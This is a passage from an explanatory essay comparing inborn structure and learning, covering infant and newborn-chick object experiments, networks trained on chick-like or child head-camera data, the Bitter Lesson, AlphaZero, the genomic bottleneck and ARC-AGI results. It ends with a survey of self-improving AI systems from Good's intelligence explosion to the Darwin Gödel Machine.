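She also argues that a child can't learn how objects behave without first picking them out of the scene, and that infants pick them out by the same three principles. She concludes that the principles can't be learned. This argument assumes that a learner has no other way to find objects, which researchers can test with networks trained on raw images.

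### Doubts about looking times

Bremner et al. point out that the method assumes longer looking means the infant has noticed a violation of physical reality. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) let infants watch a solid screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, and then put a box behind it. In the possible event the screen stopped at the box, and in the impossible event it kept going through the space where the box stood. Baillargeon took longer looking at the impossible event as evidence that infants knew the box was still there. Novelty can't explain that preference, because the infants had already been watching the full swing. But infants who had not yet tired of the swinging screen might also prefer the full swing. In the test with the unexplained change of direction, infants tended to look longer at the physically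 normal outcome, and Spelke attributed this to its looking newer. So longer looking can indicate surprise at impossible physics in one study and a preference for novelty in another.

Older children sometimes do worse than the infants seem to. *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) tested 153 two-year-olds with search tasks adapted from the infant studies. When a hidden shelf was in the path of a falling ball, the children searched in the wrong place. Spelke can reply that core knowledge is unconscious and separate from the explicit reasoning that a search may need. But she also holds that core knowledge supports action and lasts for life, so the two-year-olds' failure still needs an explanation.

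Most of the infants in these studies were also several months old. Science News' *Babies show eye for object lessons* reports an experiment by Scott Johnson and colleagues in which four-month-olds learned to expect a ball to come out from behind a box. Johnson's team concluded that babies acquire the idea that objects persist between four and six months of age.

Spelke's best answer is evidence from newborns. In a study with Philip Kellman, four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When its two visible ends moved together, the infants treated them as one rod, looking longer if the researchers then revealed two pieces with a gap. They showed no preference when the rod had been still. Newborns also perceive a moving rod as whole, but only if it moves in rapid jumps. This suggests that the ability comes from the superior colliculus, a region beneath the cortex. But the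 ability has clear limits. Ten-month-olds who watched a toy duck and a shoe appear in turn from behind one screen were not surprised to find only one object there.

### Chicks in controlled worlds

Newborn babies have usually seen something before an experiment starts, and researchers can't raise a baby in a bare room. They can raise a chick in one, because chicks walk on the day they hatch and don't need a parent. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University controls everything its chicks see. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* describes how the researchers incubate the eggs in darkness and carry each chick, still in the dark, to its own 66-by-42-centimetre chamber. Two opposite walls are computer screens, which display the only objects in the chamber.

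*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) builds on Wood's experiment with 35 newborn chicks. For a week, each chick saw one object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint on the first thing they see moving, which means they become attached to it and try to stay near it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and a strange one on the other, and measured where the chick spent its time. The chicks recognised their object from the familiar range of angles and from eleven new ones, even when the new view differed more from the familiar view, pixel by pixel, than the strange object did.

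Chicks need the right kind of experience to recognise objects. If an object moves too fast or too jerkily during the first week, they form distorted memories of it and fail to recognise it from new angles. They also need objects with surfaces, since chicks in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* did not recognise line drawings of the same shapes. When the experience is suitable, a week with a single object is enough.

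Object permanence, the expectation that a hidden object still exists, seems to need even less experience. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world where no object ever passed behind another, and the chicks still passed tests of object permanence. Chicks raised in a world where objects changed place while out of sight also behaved as if hidden objects stayed where they were. A learner that simply adapted to what it saw should have come to expect the opposite.

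This design rules out seeing as the source of the expectation, but it can't show what the source is. *Woods new preprint on object permanence*, a LessWrong post, offers three possible explanations. The chick's learning method may favour lasting objects. Waves of activity in the retina may have trained the brain before the chick hatched. Or the behaviour may come from fixed circuits in the brainstem that don't learn, like the reflex that turns an animal's head towards a sudden noise. Only the last is close to an inborn concept, and it may be more like a reflex than an idea.

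Other chick studies support inborn expectations of some kind. Medical Xpress (2024) describes chicks that had felt either smooth or bumpy objects in the dark. When they first saw such objects, their choices depended on which kind they had touched, so they could match touch to sight without practice. Chicks without visual experience also had expectations about upward and downward movement that suggest some sense of gravity, which Spelke found missing in young infants. However, *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability in Newborn Chicks* casts doubt on an earlier finding that newborn chicks learn which shapes tend to follow which in a sequence. The study tried to reproduce that finding with over 250 times more data per chick.

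### Networks raised like chicks

Pandey and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual camera around in it, turning and tilting the camera as a chick moves its head. They trained neural networks from scratch on the unlabeled images, 10,000 for each of the chicks' four rearing conditions. They then froze the weights and tested whether the networks' internal values distinguished the familiar object from the strange one at angles held back for the test. Networks trained with five different methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would score 50%.

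The test gave the networks some help. To read out each answer, the researchers trained a small program on labelled images of both objects from eleven ranges of angles, whereas a chick had seen one object from one range. With labels from only one range, the networks did worse but still well above chance. In a stricter test without labels, the networks had to redraw each image, and redrawing the familiar object more accurately counted as recognising it. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers passed.

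For this skill, built-in structure and learning could largely replace each other. Convolutional networks are built to assume that nearby parts of an image belong together, which helped a lot even before training. An untrained convolutional network with 34 layers scored 76.1%, and one with 10 layers scored 60.1%. Training raised the 10-layer network to 88.9% but added only 4.2 points to the 34-layer one. A four-layer network started near chance, at 52.5%, and reached 77.2% by learning to treat images seen within about a third of a second as views of the same thing. Transformers, which lack the built-in assumption about space, also learned the task but scored moderately lower.

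Newborn animals may receive a lot of visual data, which would weaken the common claim that networks need far more data than animals. Pandey and colleagues assume that the brain takes in roughly ten images a second, so an animal that sleeps half the time gets about 430,000 images on its first day and three million in its first week. Their largest training set, 80,000 images, corresponds to about four hours of a chick's life. By the same estimate, Kellman and Spelke's four-month-olds had seen about 50 million images.

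These results show that a learner can recognise an object from a new angle without an inborn idea of an object. Chicks may still have such an idea, because they could recognise objects by a different method from the models. The space-time models, which learned from the order of images, tended to fail at the same angles as the chicks, so a shared method is more likely. But neither this study nor the next one tested object permanence, the expectation that a hidden object still exists. That is harder than recognising a familiar object.

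Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, tested whether real and artificial chicks raised with one object against one background could recognise the object when the background changed. The real chicks still recognised it, but none of the artificial chicks did, because their networks had learned the object and its background together.

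### A body that filters experience

*Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, takes a position between inborn concepts and learning from raw experience. It proposes that the brain starts as a general-purpose learner and the body supplies the specialised structure. The retina, cochlea, skin and muscles stay relatively stable while the brain adapts to whatever they deliver. Before birth, the body produces activity that first organises the cortex, and after birth it generates and filters experience. On this view, object perception develops without inborn knowledge of objects.

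Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, tested the parts of this claim that concern life after birth. Chicks raised with one object sort new objects by shape rather than colour. The researchers trained transformers on 80,000 images from a virtual chamber. The networks grouped new objects by colour before training, and all but the smallest grouped them by shape afterwards.

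The researchers then took away parts of the experience that a moving body provides:

- Shuffling the order of the images prevented the networks from learning shape.
- Keeping the head still while the virtual animal moved around left most networks with only a partial sense of shape.
- Jumping from place to place, without the views in between, had a similar effect.
- Allowing only sideways changes of position let 4 of 10 extra networks learn shape, against 9 of 10 that could move freely.

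These networks would therefore have learned much less from a still camera in the same room. But convolutional networks in the same experiments learned shape under nearly every restriction except shuffled images, so their built-in assumptions about space could make up for a restricted body.

The transformers started with no concept of shape, but they had a built-in learning rule that gave similar representations to images close together in time. Networks without a rule of that kind learned shape only partly or not at all. Some of the training images were also turned grey, and the colours of others were shifted. Without these changes, the transformers kept sorting by colour.

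Pandey and colleagues then replaced the changes with a crude artificial retina, which registered colour only in a small central area and grey everywhere else. The human eye has about 60 million rods, which don't distinguish colours, and 3 million cones, which do. All but the smallest network learned shape when the colour area was about as small as in a human eye, but not when it was larger. This is good evidence that an eye's structure can replace changes that engineers had made by hand. It doesn't explain the chicks, though, because a chicken's retina has more cones than rods.

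Justin Wood draws a much broader conclusion in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, where he compares brain development to protein folding. A protein chain settles into a low-energy shape that genes don't specify, and Wood thinks brains likewise settle into structures that predict their surroundings well. He reports that virtual fish controlled by networks that develop this way learned to swim in groups without any inborn social knowledge. He also says that number, navigation and language develop in models of this kind, but the evidence for object recognition is far more detailed.

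The two sides come closest on activity before birth. Spelke cites recordings from fetal mice in which cells in the retina, long before the eyes open, produce patterns like those an animal sees as it walks forward. She suggests that similar activity might simulate solid objects moving and colliding, and so prepare infants for their first sight of them. This is a guess, and no experiment has yet found simulated collisions, but it begins to answer Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), who complain that Spelke treats core knowledge as a product of evolution without explaining how it develops in each infant. If the guess is right, the knowledge is learned from training data that evolution supplies, and whether to call it "innate" is partly a question of wording. The content of the activity would still matter, because patterns that merely organise the visual system would support the idea of a general-purpose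 learner, while simulated collisions would teach infants about physics.

### Video from a child's head

Children learn words in cluttered homes, from people who are often talking about something else. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera worn by one child. The network learned to give a video frame and the words spoken at that moment similar internal values, and to give mismatched pairs different ones. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the network learns similar values for the word and the sight.

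Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, report that the original network picked the right image out of four in 61.6% of trials, where guessing gives 25%. The test covered 22 common things from the child's surroundings. CLIP, a network OpenAI trained on a vast collection of captioned web images, got 66.7% on the same test. The original network did only modestly well on 64 kinds of object pictured outside the child's surroundings.

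Vong and Lake repeated the study with about 500 hours of video from three children, using software to transcribe the speech. With three and a half times as much data from the first child, accuracy rose only to 63.2%. On a new test with 41 kinds of thing, the best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43% for the three children. Vong and Lake suspect the third child's network did worst because the parents often talked about things the camera wasn't showing.

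These networks show that a general method can learn some word meanings from one child's surroundings, without inborn assumptions about what words refer to. They can't show that children learn this way. The networks' training also still depends on a body, because the child's choices about where to look affected what the video shows.

Later work has made the achievement look smaller. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 863 hours of video from infants' head cameras and on three other collections of similar size. They scored how well the words in each collection matched the images, from 0 (no better than random pairing) to 1. They then tested the networks on words and simple grammar using two-choice questions, on which guessing gives 50%.

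| Training data | Match between words and images | Network that matches images to text | Network that writes captions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Infants' head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |

To check that the match was the cause, Lin and colleagues gave photographs the wrong captions. The matching network still scored 64.6% when half the captions were wrong, but its score fell to chance when all of them were.

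Lin's result seems to contradict Vong and Lake's, but the tests differed. Vong and Lake tested their network on frames from the same child's videos, using the things that child saw and heard about most often. Lin's tests included rarer words, grammar and images from outside the videos. A network that can match "ball" to images from one child's videos may fail on images from elsewhere.

Infants learn language from much the same input as the networks, so they must get more out of it. Lin and colleagues suggest that networks would need to follow gaze and pointing, connect speech with things seen a moment ago or about to appear, and link words to actions and their effects. A child can also hold up a toy and wait for someone to name it, which a network cannot do with a recording. Lin and colleagues have set a public challenge in which entrants may train only on the infants' videos, with no other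 images, text or sound, so any improvement has to come from what they build into the learner.

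## Comparisons of machines with more and less built in

Unlike biologists, who can't raise a chick without its genes, engineers can choose what to build into a program before it starts learning, then make another version with less built in. AI researchers have made such choices since the 1950s, and Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about how they turned out.

### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) claims that general methods that can use ever more computing power, such as search and learning, end up far ahead of methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, so much more of it is available soon after a research project ends. During the few years of the project, though, computing power looks more or less fixed, and the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. This knowledge helps at first and then stops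 helping, and it complicates programs in ways that make the extra computing power harder to use.

The evidence comes from the history of four fields. In chess, a program using deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more calculation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

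Sutton concludes that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and should build in only the methods that can discover such things. This list closely resembles the core knowledge that Chollet wants developers to build in.

The history supports this conclusion less firmly than it supports the general advice about computing power. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, searched deeply but judged positions by about 8,000 features, many of which its designers had adjusted with help from grandmasters. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution (the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image) and certain other invariances. Rodney Brooks's reply, *A Better Lesson*, argues that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks and the data. Sutton's claim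 is also hard to refute because it concerns "the long run", and he expects hand-built knowledge to be ahead at any early stage.

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview, Sutton said there was "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". The 2019 essay had already made this point. He complains that researchers who are fond of prior knowledge tend to neglect learning in practice. Sutton sees language models as both an example and a counterexample of the lesson. They improved enormously by using more computing power, but they rely on what people have written, and he expects that to hold them back eventually.

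### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The best-known experiment on this question comes from Google DeepMind, where David Silver led the work. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. It also used features of the board that people had designed. In 2017 Silver and colleagues published *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, which described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that began with random play and never saw a human game. It learned in a cycle:

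1. In each position, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulations. A neural network guides the search by guessing which moves are good and who will win.
2. The program plays a move that the search favours, and so on to the end of the game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the search's choices and the winner more accurately.
4. The improved network guides the next search better.

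AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

| Program | Training | Opponent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days, 4.9 million games | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | Won 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days, 29 million games | AlphaGo Master, a stronger 2017 version | Won 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
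| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | Won 61% of games |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. But DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games, so the full nine hours of training would have taken a single chip about five years.

The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver's team measured the network's contribution on the Elo rating scale, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and combining two networks into one added roughly another 600.

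Two other comparisons come closer. AlphaGo Master used much the same learning method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed features, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. The team also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human experts. The imitator was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in play within a day.

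### What AlphaZero still had built in

Silver's team described AlphaZero as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero were given the rules of Go. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that people had invented and the programs did not learn from data. Their networks used convolution, which suits a board where the same pattern can occur anywhere. AlphaGo Zero also trained on rotated and reflected copies of positions, because its designers knew that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

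Search added greatly to AlphaGo Zero's strength. By Silver's own figures, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played its first choice. A player rated that far below its opponent should win about one game in 200,000.

Later programs managed without some of the items on Marcus's list. AlphaZero did not use rotated and reflected positions, and still won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, although it also had far more training. MuZero (2019) matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without a built-in simulator of the rules. It learned to predict the consequences of moves, though the software still supplied the legal moves for the current position. All these programs kept the tree search. Sutton does not object to this, since search is one of the two general methods his essay recommends. Marcus counts search as innate machinery too, so he and Sutton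 partly disagree about what counts as knowledge.

Marcus also proposed ten things that AI systems might need from the start, including representations of objects, a grasp of causes, the difference between a kind of thing and a particular thing, and a way to weigh costs against benefits. Board games cannot test most of these, because nothing is hidden and the rules settle every consequence. They also allow unlimited practice, which the office agent can't get with Ms Lindqvist. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would play 182,500 games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days of training, about 27 times as many. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes experience into account, so by that definition AlphaGo Zero looks much less intelligent than its results suggest.

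### The genomic bottleneck

Animals can't have 27 lifetimes of practice either, and many can do a good deal within hours of birth. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from wiring shaped by evolution rather than from clever learning methods. But a genome is far too small to list every connection in that wiring.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. To record where one connection goes, one has to pick out a neuron from 100 billion, which takes about 37 bits. The full list would therefore need

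10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The problem arises only in large brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a list of its wiring takes about 63,000 bits, and its genome holds around 200 million.

Zador concludes that the human genome must contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which others nearby. He calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it may be useful, because a rule short enough to fit in the genome is more likely to work in new situations than a detailed list of connections.

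Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain. Every neuron in the large network has a label, a short string of binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between those neurons, so running it on every pair builds the large network.

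For example, a layer that connects 784 input values to 800 neurons has 627,200 weights. Ten-digit labels are enough to tell the neurons apart, and a small network with 20 inputs, 30 hidden units and one output has only 661 weights, about 950 times fewer.

The researchers then tested the large network before any training of its own. They could compress several standard types of network by several orders of magnitude, and the rebuilt networks could perform nearly as well before training as fully trained ones. Networks that had passed through the bottleneck also learned new tasks and datasets more easily on the harder problems, but not on simple ones. This partly supports Zador's suggestion that the bottleneck favours general rules.

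The experiment shows that a small description can encode a specific skill, such as recognising pictures. It doesn't show that a genome works this way, because the researchers found the small network with gradient descent, while evolution uses mutation and selection. Their compression was also far less than the genome's. Koulakov has estimated that the human genome compresses the cortex alone 400,000-fold, which no existing technology can match.

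In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019), Adam Gaier and David Ha searched for patterns of connection that would work without trained weights, when every connection had the same randomly chosen weight. Some of the resulting networks could steer a simulated racing car or recognise handwritten digits far better than chance, so the pattern of connections can itself contain a skill. But they tested a great many networks on the task during the search, which was a form of learning.

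### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Language models, like animals, start out with abilities they did not learn on the job. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining on human text "our crappy evolution". He was responding to Sutton, who had said that AI should learn from experience as animals do. Karpathy gave the example of a newborn zebra, which is soon on its feet and following its mother. It can't have learned that so quickly by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of it. Nobody can rerun evolution, and predicting internet text is the practical way to give a machine a comparable start. Karpathy thinks the result is a different kind of mind, more like a ghost than an animal, because it is distilled from documents that people wrote.

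The comparison holds in one important respect, since both processes shape a learner before its own experience begins and leave it able to learn quickly afterwards. Language models' ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the context emerged from training them to predict text, without anyone programming it.

But a trained model passes on far more than a genome does. Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) has a version with 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, around 1,000 times the capacity of the human genome. That leaves room for a vast number of facts as well as general rules. Karpathy suspects this is a disadvantage, because models rely on remembered material when they face something new. He would like to build a much smaller "cognitive core" that keeps the ability to solve problems and drops most of the knowledge. The advantage Shuvaev and colleagues found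 for compressed networks on new tasks fits this idea, though their networks were tiny by comparison.

Evolution also selects animals by how well they survive and reproduce, whereas pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that people wrote using what they had learned over their lifetimes. The model therefore inherits something closer to a culture than to a set of instincts. Its training data includes thousands of descriptions of dropped cups, but the model, unlike the zebra, has no built-in sense of balance.

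A third difference is that animals' brains keep changing after birth, while most models' weights stay fixed. Sutton expects this difference to disappear. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he predicted that people will copy an experienced robot and let the copy keep learning, rather than train intelligent robots from scratch. No animal can pass on what it has learned in its genes. If Sutton is right, machines will inherit everything that earlier machines learned, and the line between innate and learned knowledge will depend on when somebody made the copy.

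### ARC-AGI-2 as a test bed

ARC-AGI-2 allows more direct comparisons, because researchers have tried it with everything from hand-written symbolic programs to very large language models. A puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), every puzzle has its own rule, and solving one requires only core knowledge, not language or facts. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle.

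| System | Weights | What it brings to a new puzzle | Score | Puzzle set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | A network design that respects the symmetries of the puzzles | 4% | Public |
| TRM | 7 million | Training on ARC puzzles alone | 8% | Public |
| AlexNot | None | Hand-written pattern matchers and a program search | 13.33% | Public |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | About 4 billion | Pretraining on text, then training on synthetic puzzles | 24.03% | Private |
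| Frieder's system, 2026 | 176 billion before compression | Pretraining on text, with agents that write and test programs | 87.22% | Competition leaderboard |

The puzzle sets differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Designers can also study the public puzzles while building their systems.

### Small networks without pretraining

The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, starts with random weights and never sees any text. It keeps a current answer and a separate working state. It updates the state several times, revises the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the easier first version of the test, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Other small systems have come close. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

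TRM has "no pretraining" only in a limited sense. Its usual training data includes the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the test answers, along with many rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies of each puzzle. People knew that these changes leave the underlying task the same, and the copies teach this to the network. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), summarising an earlier analysis, attributes about ten points of TRM's score to answering 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and combining the answers. The network also receives a label that identifies each puzzle, and its accuracy falls to zero without these labels. Its first answer, before any revision, already reaches about 94% of the final accuracy. TRM's recursive reasoning therefore contributes less to its score than the model's name suggests.

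Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, compared TRM and VARC more fairly by keeping the test puzzles out of the earlier training. VARC has 18 million weights and more visual structure built in than TRM. It places each grid on a canvas and treats it as a picture (Hu, 2026, *ARC Is a Vision Problem*). Both models trained on each test puzzle's examples before answering it, and the researchers varied how much training the models had before that.

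On ARC-AGI-1, TRM's best score was 19.63% without earlier training and 37.50% with it, while VARC's best scores were 35.50% without it and 40.00% with it. VARC, which has more built-in structure, thus needed earlier training much less. This resembles what Pandey and colleagues found when they compared convolutional networks with transformers in the chick chamber. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck warn against ranking the two designs, because VARC has more than twice as many weights and they ran each setting only once. The effect of practice on the puzzle itself is clearer, since about twenty times as much practice improved the score in every setting, though it took more than ten times as much computation.

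CompressARC has the least experience of all. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, train a new, randomly initialised network on each puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description of the grids. The method takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. But Liao and Gu designed the network so that recolouring, rotating or reordering the examples would not affect how it works, and gave it operations suited to shapes on grids. It could do without pretraining because they had already built much of what it needed into its design.

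### A program without neural networks

AlexNot, the program in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), has no neural network. It looks for a short program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It scores candidates by their number of errors and their complexity, and an evolutionary search changes the better ones and tries again. Pattern matchers based on core knowledge suggest which pieces to try.

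Suppose every blue cell in a puzzle turns red. A program that changes blue to red and one that lists the position of every blue cell would both fit the examples perfectly. The first is chosen because it is much shorter. It is also the only one of the two that works on the new grid. The pattern matchers matter because there are far too many possible programs to try them all.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, or 16 of 120. It used 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035, compared with $0.20 for NVARC. Case and Danger put it on a par with the third-placed entry of 2025, which scored 12.64%, but that entry faced hidden puzzles. They then combined AlexNot with NVARC and reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored about 27.6% on the 2025 leaderboard, so AlexNot probably added about four points. This modest gain cost almost nothing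 and suggests that the two systems solve partly different puzzles.

Case and Danger also adapted AlexNot to look for differential equations, and report that it rediscovered known laws in physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements. The orbit network described earlier was trained on ten million solar systems and did not learn Newton's law. The comparison favours AlexNot partly because it can only output formulas, whereas the network's task was to predict positions, which did not require a formula. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that AI would benefit from more symbolic reasoning than it has now, though they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

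### What pretrained systems add

The ARC-AGI-2 scores of pretrained systems rose quickly. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. A network of 76 million weights trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the leaderboard, more than four times TRM's 8%, but the two were tested on different puzzles.

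The gap between that network and Frieder's 87.22% cannot be attributed to pretraining alone, because Frieder's model was over 2,000 times larger before compression. Several agents also worked separately on each puzzle, writing programs and testing them on the examples, and another step then checked and revised their answers. Human knowledge also enters through training data. According to NVIDIA, whose researchers built NVARC, the team used stronger models to create a large collection of ARC-style puzzles in advance, so that the final model needed only to recognise and adapt patterns.

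Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the reasoning of current AI systems depended on whether their training had covered the relevant knowledge, which they said was not true of people. Later scores can't show whether this is still the case, because developers have had more time to train on similar puzzles. To find out, an experiment would need to keep model size, computing power and practice puzzles the same and change only the text the model was first trained on. Nobody has published such an experiment at this scale.

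The test also favours programs with core knowledge built in. Its designers made every puzzle solvable with core knowledge and published training puzzles that display all the concepts needed, so anyone who builds those concepts into a program is building in what the designers put into the test. AlexNot's score shows that core knowledge is an efficient starting point for puzzles designed around it, but not that a learner needs it to book a site visit or couldn't have learned the concepts for itself.

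In its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra wrote symbolic models of the games without a symbolic system built into its harness. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating after nearly a decade of arguing for symbolic world models, but warned that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. The result does vindicate his claim that such models are useful. OpenAI has not explained in detail how Astra works, but the ability probably came from training, which would favour Sutton's view that a system can learn to build such models for itself.

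## Systems that change themselves

GPT-6 Astra probably got its skill at symbolic notes from training that people at OpenAI designed and ran. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked what would happen if a machine could make such improvements to itself, and several groups have recently built systems that do so on a small scale.

### An explosion and a proof

The mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known argument in 1966. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make", a line that Ren and colleagues quote at the head of their survey.

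The argument does not establish how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10 points better on some scale, and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If r is 1.2, the gains keep growing, reaching about 52 points at the tenth redesign, and self-improvement leads to an explosion.

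Good also gave no mechanism. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO came closer to one in the early 1980s. It stored its own rules of thumb as pieces of code, which it could change, combine and test. But it was poor at telling which changes were good. Schmidhuber pointed out in 1987 that it relied on its user to interpret the results and weed out rules that led nowhere.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 solves that problem with mathematical proof. One part of the machine does its ordinary job while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, its surroundings and what counts as reward. The machine carries out a rewrite only once it has proved that

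E[reward | switch to the new code now] > E[reward | keep the old code and go on searching],

where E is the reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a proved rewrite is also better than waiting. The rewrite may change any part of the machine, including the proof searcher. If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that it should expect to regret.

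Almost no useful change to a real system meets the condition. To prove that the office agent should always offer afternoons first, the machine would need true axioms about how clients behave. It would also need a proof about the combined effect of billions of weights, which people can mostly discover only by running the model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. A tool for running tests seems bound to help, but one designed for a particular set-up may confuse the agent in another. There is also a limit in principle. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine would have to pass over some useful rewrites.

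Schmidhuber had tried a less demanding rule in the 1990s, the success-story algorithm. It lets a system modify itself without proof, checks whether reward has come faster since, and undoes the changes if it has not. Recent systems also rely on trial instead of proof.

### Four things a system can change

Recent systems differ in which part of themselves they can edit:

- Notes and skills. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves the programs it writes and uses them again later.
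- The code of the harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the software around its language model.
- The weights. A method called SEAL has a model write its own training material and then train on it.
- The procedure that makes the changes. Hyperagents, from 2026, can also edit the part of the system that decides what to edit and how.

A note helps only when the harness loads it, whereas an edit to the harness can affect every job, and a change to the procedure for making changes affects all later ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) separates Voyager from Hyperagents on this last point, because Voyager gains skills but always acquires them the same way. Continual backpropagation, which keeps a network able to learn by replacing its least useful units, has a similar limit, because people wrote the replacement rule and the network cannot change it. Unlike a living cell, none of these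 systems makes the hardware it runs on.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

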